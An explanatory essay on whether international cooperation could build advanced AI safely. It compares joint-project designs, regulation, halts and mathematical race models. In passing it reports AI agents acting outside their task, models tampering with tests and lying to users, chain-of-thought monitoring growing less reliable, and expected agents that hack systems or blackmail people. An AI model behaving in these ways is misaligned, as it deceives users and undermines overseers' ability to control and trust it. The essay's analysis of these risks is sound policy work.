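# Can international cooperation build advanced AI safely, or must alignment be solved first?

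## What the question asks

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research nonprofit, argue for a worldwide ban on building AI that is much smarter than people. One reply is that states could build it together instead, carefully, so that no country has to hurry. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, answers: "Because we don't have the technical ability to build it safely."

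The answer matters beyond the book because calls for cooperation have become common in the AI industry. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, three leading American AI companies, all said in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to seek agreements even with authoritarian governments. Some of the people who call for cooperation also say that nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe. If they are right, it is fair to ask what states could do together that they cannot do apart.

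Much of the disagreement comes from vague terms. "Cooperation" covers at least four arrangements, and "alignment must come first" can mean at least three things.

### Alignment, AGI, superintelligence and the race

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or overseers intend, even when it could do otherwise unnoticed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), similarly argues in *An Alien Mind* that future AIs must hold to human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, from value alignment, which is the ability to act on broad principles when instructions are unclear or in conflict, or when the situation is unlike anything in training. When he discusses the long-term importance of alignment research, he generally means value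 alignment.

The difficulty starts with how developers make these systems, which is by training them rather than writing their behaviour line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that an automated training process sets hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights, and that nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give the system a particular goal. Developers reward good behaviour in training and have to hope it carries over to situations the training did not include.

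Values that an AI learns in some settings sometimes fail to carry over to others. Pachocki gives the example of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) did not try to manipulate people into helping them, but they took other actions that lay outside their task and went against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Milder failures are routine. Scher and colleagues point out that current models exploit unintended solutions and lie to their users, despite their developers' best efforts. For instance, a model whose job is to make a program pass its tests may tamper with the tests.

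Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, but definitions vary. Scher and colleagues require human-level performance across all cognitive domains. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a stricter definition in its working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The system must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. The difference matters for a treaty whose terms depend on when AGI arrives. Under Forethought's draft, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when a system has met the definition.

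Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Many researchers expect it to follow AGI quickly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject written for MIRI, points to the board game Go, where AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within about a year. Go is an easier case than most because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Pachocki says that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than others. A stronger reason to expect a quick transition is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Scher and colleagues think this loop could lead from automated AI research to substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years. Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki strongly expects that the current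 pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If so, a deal that takes effect only after AGI arrives would have very little time to work.

By late 2026 AI has already moved far in this direction. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Constantin (2026) writes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that in September OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Models are also becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems.

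People fear a superintelligent system that pursues its own goals and that nobody can correct. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. These figures are judgements with no track record behind them, and they vary considerably from person to person, but they explain why people who disagree about nearly everything else in this debate take the question seriously.

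The race is the competition among companies, and among countries, to reach more capable AI first. Any leading company could in theory slow down, but Huamani and Chan describe several pressures against it. Competition between the companies has driven part of the progress, investors expect returns, and the White House does not want to lose its lead over China. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would do better if all held back, but each does worse by holding back alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The country that paused would then have lost its lead, and someone else would build the dangerous system only slightly later.

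The question involves two kinds of risk. Race risk comes from developers cutting back on safety to stay ahead of one another. Residual technical risk is what remains when a developer has no rival and takes every precaution it knows. Nearly everyone accepts that a good agreement could reduce race risk. Yudkowsky and Soares's one-line answer is about residual technical risk, which they think is enormous.

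### Four forms of cooperation

The question put to Yudkowsky and Soares contrasts cooperation with a ban, which is slightly odd, since a worldwide ban would take more cooperation than almost anything states have tried. It helps to sort the proposals by what the parties would do.

In a **joint project**, one organisation, overseen by several governments, develops advanced AI. Forethought's note describes such a project, led by a coalition of democracies including the United States, that would build AGI and then superintelligence. The main attraction of a monopoly is that, with no rival close behind, the project could pause for months at a time during the most dangerous stretch to work on misalignment. The main worry is that a monopoly concentrates power. This form of cooperation is the most open to the objection that nobody has the technical ability, because the project must eventually build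 a system that nobody knows how to make safe.

Under **joint regulation**, separate developers continue their work under common limits that each side can check. In Huamani and Chan's summary, Amodei describes a range of possible agreements. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A still harder one would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. The hardest would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

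The best-known plan of this type is Plan A, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* that its linchpin is "a joint AI regulatory regime".

These rungs need very different amounts of technical knowledge. Governments can forbid the use of AI for bioweapons without any theory of alignment. Testing before release requires more knowledge, because a test is worth little if nobody knows what a pass means. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told Huamani and Chan that regulation will have less force unless companies develop "scientifically valid" ways of testing their models. She is asking for good measurement, which is less than a solution to alignment, but the two overlap when testers need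 to measure whether a system would behave differently unobserved.

A **joint halt** is an international ban on developing more capable general AI until it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues have drafted one that would be led by the United States and China, could last for decades, and would leave people free to use today's AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 71,390 signatures, is a shorter version of the demand. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". Countries cooperating on a halt need to be able to recognise forbidden work, but they do not need to know how to align AI.

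Finally, there is **shared safety research**, in which scientists and governments work together on the technical problem without restricting anyone's development programme. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, sets out an international agenda that includes evaluating AI systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, and checking that they work as specified. Such an agenda is politically easy to accept because it restrains nobody, but for the same reason it does not directly address the race.

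Real proposals combine these. Members of Forethought's joint project would agree to ban the largest training runs everywhere else, so outsiders would face something close to a halt. Most advocates of a halt would also want a large programme of safety research alongside it. An objection that rules out one part of a proposal may not apply to the rest.

### First before what?

The claim "alignment must be solved first" doesn't specify what alignment must come before. The most sweeping reading, that it must come *before any cooperation starts*, is hard to defend, because the purpose of shared safety research is to solve alignment, and a halt is a response to not having solved it. People who think the problem is unsolved are often the ones asking for cooperation soonest. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help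 build the tools for slowing AI development, in case it becomes necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares don't hold the sweeping view either, since they want states to agree on a ban now, though they think humanity should build smarter-than-human AI eventually.

The sweeping view is still partly right when it comes to ending a deal. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes "red-lighting", which is halting further progress, from "green-lighting", which is approving further steps once they are safe enough. He thinks an international regime becomes harder to design once it has to do both. For example, inspectors from several countries might need to see algorithms that each country would rather keep secret. States could sign a halt while knowing very little about alignment, but to lift it sensibly they would need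 to know much more and agree that they knew it.

On a narrower reading, alignment must come before a joint effort scales past some level of capability, so "solved" becomes a matter of degree. In Carlsmith's version, people need enough time at each stage of development to make sure that the next stage's AIs won't destroy humanity. Pachocki similarly wants confidence in safety to limit scaling, with developers producing a safety case for each more capable system, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given step. On this reading, states can found a joint project today, provided it can stop.

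The dispute is then over where the level lies and whether anyone would notice reaching it. Scher and colleagues would stop before AI can automate AI research. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, success at earlier stages would prove little. Pachocki has more faith in learning along the way, because past advances in alignment have generally come together with advances in AI. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, where people or other AIs read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This became possible only once models reasoned this way. But he also reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less as its models improve, which weakens the case for expecting each stage to supply the tools for the next.

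The most modest reading, which few people in the debate would reject, is that alignment must come *before AI is given real power*, such as control of critical infrastructure, weapons or its own further development. Under this reading, states can cooperate and even build advanced AI, so long as people still make the important decisions and can take back any power they delegate.

Pachocki's position is an example of rejecting the sweeping reading while accepting the modest one. He believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He concludes that governments should make international coordination a top priority now, while alignment is still unsolved. But he specifies that the AI used to secure infrastructure and guard against rogue agents must be *aligned*, and he wants people to remain part of the process by which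 AI improves itself. These views are compatible because an early agreement buys time for the alignment work, which has to be finished before power is handed over.

His essay also raises the main difficulty for the modest reading, which assumes that AI has only the power people choose to give it. Pachocki expects agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and to find collaborators by bargaining with people, tricking them or blackmailing them. A system with those abilities could acquire power that no government had granted. Deciding to build it would then also mean deciding to empower it, so a joint project would need its answer on alignment before training the system, rather than before handing it power.

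## Designs for building advanced AI jointly

If a joint project needs a solution to alignment before it trains a very capable system, its designers should explain where that solution will come from. Some designers do this at length, while others write mostly about votes, shares and datacentres.

### One label for four kinds of institution

Many of the proposals are called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund and run together, but the name covers different plans. The Simon Institute, a think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used it. The essayist who wrote *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, on the forum LessWrong, summarized the catalogue in a reply to a reader, but drafted the reply with the AI model Claude, so the wording may not be the Institute's. According to this summary, some people use the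 name for a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial labs. Others mean an international institute that tests models for safety, or a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power. Only some mean a joint project that would itself build frontier models.

These designs differ widely. Chatham House, a London think tank, raised the idea of a CERN-like body as a way to work on AI governance in a "depoliticized" setting. The European Commission's scientific advisers used the same label in April 2024 for a facility that would give academics more computing power and data, as Science|Business (2024) reported. Critics complained that the advisers' plan was too narrow and had no concrete budget. Because neither body would try to build AGI, people who think that nobody can build superintelligence safely have no reason to object to either of them, though people who want to end the race have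 little reason to be excited.

### MAGIC: a single lawful developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early and unusually strict proposal for a true joint project. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid all other training runs above a compute limit (the suggested figure is 10²⁴ FLOP) and would require cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs. The consortium would lower the limit over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would stay legal.

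The United States and China could champion the treaty with a first group of supporters, but they would have to promise early on that every other country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to join the ban and share the benefits, but membership would not give a state access to the research. A small, carefully vetted staff would do the sensitive work in separate compartments at a site cut off from the internet. Staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could face prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues give Singapore as an example of a suitable location because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

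They give no voting rule. This is a large omission for a body with a worldwide monopoly on what could be the most powerful technology in existence, though they say they are leaving political feasibility aside.

They are much more definite about alignment. They believe nobody understands the internal workings of current models or knows how to align them. The consortium would therefore begin by trying to build a provably safe system about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. If that worked, it would move slowly to more capable systems, but it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough whenever it could not prove safety.

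Proof is a very demanding standard, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the safer architectures they have in mind. One reason they think such systems are possible is that humans are human-level systems, and no individual human has caused extinction. That shows that a tolerably safe human-level intelligence can exist, but not how to build one, and it has no bearing on systems far above human level. Read literally, the plan could amount to a permanent halt, even with a joint laboratory in place.

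The laboratory's safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. For example, its researchers might find a way to get today's abilities out of a much smaller opaque model by having parts people can understand do more of the work. That would count as a safety measure inside the consortium, but someone outside could apply the same method to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting results before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. They accept that this secrecy might slow safety research, which tends to benefit from many groups trying different things.

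Miotti and Akash Wasil restated the plan a few weeks later in *Taking control* (2023). In that version, the consortium's researchers study how to control very powerful systems while a global cap on compute gives them time. More ambitious development would follow once world leaders and AI experts determined that it was safe.

### Brundage: security, then safety, then scale

MAGIC needs a worldwide ban on its first day, but the "CERN for AI" that Miles Brundage describes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* could start with a few volunteers. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to pool their efforts in a civilian project that would become the leading developer over time. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on, so that nobody has to take one big risk on the others' good faith. Members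 could also sign pledges that take effect only once enough others have signed.

He would like the United States to lead. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would join early for the security work, as would countries that matter to the chip supply chain, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the members cannot put off the question of China for long, and that if the first stage goes well and stays transparent, both powers might take part.

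The order of work is central to the proposal. The members would first design and build highly secure chips and datacentres, up to the top level of the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights. They would then collaborate on safety research and agree on a plan for scaling. Only after that would they pool chips, engineers and trade secrets to push capabilities well beyond human level. Finally, they would distribute the results, often as weaker versions of the best model. Brundage argues that pooling capabilities first would create something very valuable that thieves could steal and that nobody knew how to control.

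Rivals would face no ban at the start. Members would monitor outsiders through the surveillance and espionage that states already use, and would rely on staying ahead. To protect its lead, the project might divide its algorithmic secrets among teams so that no single leaker or defector could take them all. Brundage worries that dividing them too much would make outsiders distrust the project.

He leaves the voting rules open, but his principle is to keep the capabilities in one place and spread out the power over them. Decisions with higher stakes would need approval from more people. The public would have a say in how much risk is acceptable, for example whether to tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. He also notes, as most proposals do not, that a member with a secret AI project of its own could use its votes to slow the joint project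 down while it caught up. Partly for that reason, he suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random.

In the safety stage, companies would attack each other's models to find flaws, which they rarely do now. Outside scientists would get secure access to the most capable systems to study their internals, and large numbers of AI systems would do safety research under human supervision. The companies would also merge their separate scaling policies into one and agree on a plan for safety cases. This stage would produce research progress and an agreed plan, but it could end with alignment still unsolved.

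Brundage says that if the members could not meet the agreed level of risk in time, the project could slow down, and it would have more room to do so than any company has today. But the number and skill of outside developers would limit how long it could wait, and he says his idea is not sufficient on its own. He also suggests that even a fairly reckless version of the scaling stage might be safer than the default. That is plausible if the default is an uncoordinated race, but it does not establish how dangerous the scaling stage would be.

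A more recent plan, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), also starts small. It includes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. They would agree on a pilot, run it, increase their investment according to what they learned, and then bring in the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries come in the fifth and last phase, so the allies would build together for some time before reaching agreements with their main rivals.

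### The European version

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint, starts instead from Europe's lack of an AI industry of its own. The think tank wants an institution that improves Europe's economy and security from the beginning and could one day advance the state of the art in AI. It puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. For comparison, the EU capped spending on computing at €400 million for each of its "AI factories", enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips at a time when companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000.

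The founders would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could become partial members, without votes or access to sensitive work. A board of national representatives would set strategy and approve the safety rules, with advice from two independent expert boards. The representatives would stay out of daily management. Companies could give advice but would have no role in governance.

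The institution would give part of the work to universities and firms across Europe, through programmes modelled on those of DARPA, the American defence research agency. In-house teams would build the largest models and do the work that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The institution would release its weaker models openly and license the weights of riskier ones to approved firms. Customers could use the most dangerous models only through the institution's own servers, without access to the weights.

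The Centre does not propose to ban rivals to the institution. American and Chinese companies would continue as before, and the institution would try to set an example for them.

The International Center for Future Generations includes the safety problem in its blueprint. Its earlier report, *CERN for AI*, proposed making "the scientific problem of trustworthy AI" the core mission, with several research approaches pursued in parallel. The blueprint reserves at least a quarter of compute and staff spending for basic research, which covers interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and designs with mathematical guarantees, because the Center fears that the money would otherwise drift towards quick results. Up to three-quarters could still go to scaling, applications and hardware. "Trustworthy" is also a broader term than "aligned", since a model that makes fewer factual errors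 is more trustworthy whether or not it would behave differently when unobserved.

The European Commission has set up something much smaller. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in Paris in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI". That November the Commission opened RAISE, an institute for AI in science. Semafor's *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China* put its funding at €107 million, roughly one three-hundredth of what the Centre asked for, and described it as a digital hub that would give companies and countries access to compute, data, talent and money.

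In February 2026, the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The EU's supercomputing partnership set the model's minimum size at the equivalent of 400 billion parameters and offered time on European machines (EuroHPC JU, 2026). In June, the Commission announced that the winner was a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, which will build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The EU has also extended the supercomputing partnership's mandate to "AI gigafactories", or very large computing sites, according to the Portuguese science agency FCT (*Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*).

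In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of a confederation of European AI laboratories, object to the use of the CERN name. They argue that CERN succeeded because it was founded by treaty, takes only public money, answers to no single government or company, and gathers people and equipment in one place. They say the gigafactories and the Commission's plans for AI in science have none of these features. The Grand Challenge does no better by their criteria, because a company leads the winning consortium and the project was created by a competition rather than a treaty.

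*A CERN for AI is a distraction* expresses doubt that a proper European CERN would make AI safer. It argues that unless the leading companies paused, a new European lab would trail them by two or three generations. The lab could still do useful safety research, but others would reach each new level of danger first. The essayist would support a pause in which the leading companies merged into one project, but doesn't expect that to happen, and prefers a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspection agency. In a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent, a co-author of one "CERN for AI" piece also reports having moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete with the frontier labs.

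### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete design is in the January 2026 Forethought note by the philosopher William MacAskill. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that ran early communications satellites. He expects to be wrong about many of the details, and gives them so that others can find the mistakes.

MacAskill proposes nine founders: the five countries of the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. China could join later as an ordinary member. He leaves Taiwan off the list, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join. He admits that the group does not represent most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

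Private companies would build the AI under contract; he names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. Members could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only if it approved and inspectors could confirm that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Countries that stay out but respect the project's limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all trade in AI.

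The project's training runs would be perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI development, but MacAskill accepts that because a developer with a big lead can choose when to stop. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, he adds that far more labour will be available for safety once AI systems can do research, so extra time is more valuable after that point. He thinks people could control such systems, or pay them, even if they were imperfectly aligned, as long as they were only around human level.

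Sharing the project would let the United States split the cost, recruit foreign talent and get priority access to the best chips. Its partners could also discourage it from going alone, for instance by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. MacAskill grants that many such threats look far-fetched today, but thinks they would look less so to governments that believed AGI was close.

Two safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking the result for itself. Half the computing power would be on other founders' territory, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches for the datacentres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, and two-thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock them. MacAskill suggests using a standard cryptographic method called Shamir's secret sharing. To require six of nine founders, the key would be a number hidden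 in a randomly chosen curve (a polynomial of degree five), and each founder would hold one point on it. Any six founders could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and recover the key, but five could learn nothing about it.

The encryption protects the model's weights only in storage. Somebody has to decrypt them to run the model, and a working copy might then be in an American datacentre. The remaining safeguard is the kill switches, which MacAskill doubts the United States would accept. His milder variant lets each founder destroy only the chips it owns.

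### What the United States could decide alone

Votes are proportional to equity, and the United States holds 52%. The other eight founders hold 15% between them, or just under 2% each on average (the shares add up to 100% only if the 15% is a joint total). The project reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, and non-founding members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, but major ones need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

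On ordinary questions the United States wins by itself. It can also block anything, because everyone else together has at most 48%.

Whether the United States can push through a major decision depends on which shares vote, which MacAskill doesn't fully specify. Companies that buy equity get no vote. The reserved 10% probably has none either, since he lists influence over decisions as something members have and outsiders lack. If only voting shares count, and they make up V% of all equity, the United States needs 2V/3 − 52 percentage points beyond its own 52% to reach two-thirds.

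| Shares that vote | V | US share of votes | Further points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Founders and the reserved 10% | 77 | 67.5% | none |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | none |

The United States has two-thirds of the votes without help if V is 78 or less. On the project's first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23% on sale, V is 67 or 77, so the United States would already have two-thirds. If the reserved shares never vote, it would keep two-thirds until countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

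In those cases, only the rule about founders constrains the United States. It would need the support of five of its eight partners, so any four could block it. If every share carries a vote, both rules constrain it. With five average partners, it would have about 61% of the vote and would also need some support from outside the founding group. With all eight, it would have 67%, just enough to pass.

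If "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all equity, including shares that cannot vote, the United States would always need 14.7 more percentage points. With only the founders voting, it would need the support of almost all of them, and a single average partner could block a major decision.

The summary in MacAskill's note includes the rule about founders, but his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share for amendments. If a government adopted that text unchanged and non-voting shares weren't counted, the United States could amend the treaty on its own from the first day. He presumably intends the stricter rule, and a lawyer could add it in one sentence, but the whole check on American power depends on it.

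His list of major decisions includes which company builds the system, what values it should follow, when to deploy it and when to release its weights. It leaves out whether to begin a larger training run and whether to pause one. The treaty does call for a scaling policy that a supermajority must approve, and a strict policy could bind the project on both. Otherwise, these are ordinary decisions, which the United States makes alone. Any change to the 10²⁷ limit is also an ordinary decision. The chance to pause was one of the main reasons for having a monopoly, but under these rules the partners could not vote for a pause that Washington opposed and would have to use the kill switch instead.

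### Where the designs leave alignment

Intelsat for AGI comes closest to assuming that somebody will solve alignment. The draft treaty defines a safe model as one that developers have tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control. It sets up no programme of alignment research and does not describe what happens if models keep failing the tests, even though the project aims to go on to build superintelligence. In footnotes to his newsletter, MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If companies will solve alignment anyway, the main reason for the project is to prevent a dictatorship. If they won't, the project would mainly provide more time to solve it, and how much time would depend on the size of its lead and what the US government does with it.

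The requirements the Commission has announced for its Grand Challenge cover the model's size, languages and open release, which have little to do with whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend.

Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC consortium, Brundage's plan and the Centre for Future Generations' European institution would all work on alignment themselves, so today's lack of a solution is not an objection to any of them. They differ in what they could do if alignment stayed unsolved. The European institution could hold back its own models, but others would carry on. Brundage's project could wait until outsiders began to catch up. MAGIC could in principle wait for decades, but only while its members stopped everyone else from building advanced AI.

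## How cooperation lowers the risk from racing

The more of the danger comes from hurrying, the more it helps that a joint project can pause. Researchers have built several small mathematical models of technology races. The models are far simpler than real races, but they make it easier to see which kinds of cooperation should help, and by how much.

### Why rivals who want safety still cut it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI, and later work extends this model. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as planned with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, where s is the winning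 team's safety level, whatever precautions the other teams took.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with corner-cutting. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which is a big advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but a very small one if they range from 0 to 20.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. No team in the model wants a disaster or underestimates the chance of one.

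Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.2 both start at full safety, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Each has an even chance of winning, and there is no risk of disaster. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or about 0.0083. Its expected value rises by the same amount, because it values winning at 1 and losing at 0. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens half the time, so it reduces the team's expected value by 0.005. This is less than the gain, so the team is better off lowering its safety.

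The other team can do the same sum. Once both have made the cut, neither is ahead, and each has a reason to cut again. Every round makes winning a little less attractive, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The cutting stops at s = 0.6, where another 0.01 would gain 0.005 and cost 0.005. (With n teams, the stopping point is µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.)

Each team still has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 40%, so both are worse off. Neither can fix this alone. If one team went back to full safety while its rival stayed at 0.6, the risk would fall to about 31%, but the careful team would win only 22% of the time and would be worse off by its own standards.

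*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that real governments are in this position. It describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that governments may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that by racing they make their opponents more likely to race. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, part of this objection is that e is lower than the people in charge believe.

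### Fewer teams, less enmity, and the trouble with information

Armstrong and colleagues work out the chance of disaster for three cases: teams know nobody's capability, know only their own, or know everyone's. With µ = 1.2, their formulas give:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
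| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Extra teams usually raise the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by taking risks that matter only if it wins. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

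The table shows that joint projects can leave considerable risk if they exclude a major rival. If five developers merged into two, say an American-led coalition and a Chinese programme, the risk at full enmity would fall from 0.76 to 0.40, or from 0.80 to 0.60 if the teams had more information. The remaining danger would persist until the last two merged or made a deal. The model somewhat understates the benefit of coalitions because it draws a merged team's capability from the same range as everyone else's, while a real coalition with a big lead would have more room to be careful.

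Reducing enmity between competitors also lowers the risk, even if they don't merge. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by building trust and sharing technology. The profits and sovereignty guarantees that MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would offer outsiders should also reduce enmity, because a country that receives them loses less when somebody else wins.

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its lead determines how careful it can be. Suppose it leads the runner-up by 0.3, with e = 1. The runner-up can overtake it only by accepting a safety level more than 0.3 lower. If the leader chose 0.8, the runner-up could win at just under 0.5, which it prefers to losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. When two teams are nearly level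 and both know it, the winner takes almost no precautions.

This result, which seems to count against any agreement that relies on inspections, depends on how decisive the race is. In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × its lead)), where m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 wins about 62% of the time if m is 5, and 88% if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public information is worse than private information only in very decisive races, above about m = 6 in the paper's main example. In less decisive ones, the benefit of discovering that the gap is wide, and easing off, outweighs the danger of discovering that it is narrow.

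Secrecy can also cause a race that has no basis. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in the late 1950s the United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles because its Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four.

These models also leave out the main reason for inspections, which is to check that teams are keeping an agreement, because each team chooses its safety level once and has no agreement to keep. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain there, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

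Labs could also share their discoveries, rather than only reveal who is ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing AI labs and finds that if each published its capability findings at once, they would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, because none could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late, and their findings also reach foreign rivals. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a narrower deal in which a leader shares other technical knowledge with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Sometimes this deal needs no outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping it.

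### When full effort is not enough

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, cooperation can reduce the chance of disaster to zero. A single merged team has no rivals, so it chooses s = 1, and separate teams can get the same result by binding themselves to s = 1. The risk disappears only because the model defines s = 1 as total safety. That simplification is reasonable for studying a race, but it excludes the residual technical risk that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

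It is easy to drop the assumption. Let q be the residual technical risk, which no known precaution removes, and r the race risk, which comes from the precautions the winner skipped. The world avoids disaster only if it escapes both, so, treating them as independent:

total risk = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)

If q is the same for every team, including it multiplies every payoff by 1 − q. The gain and the loss from reducing safety shrink by the same factor, so each team chooses the same safety level as in the original model. The race risk r is still 1 minus the winner's average safety.

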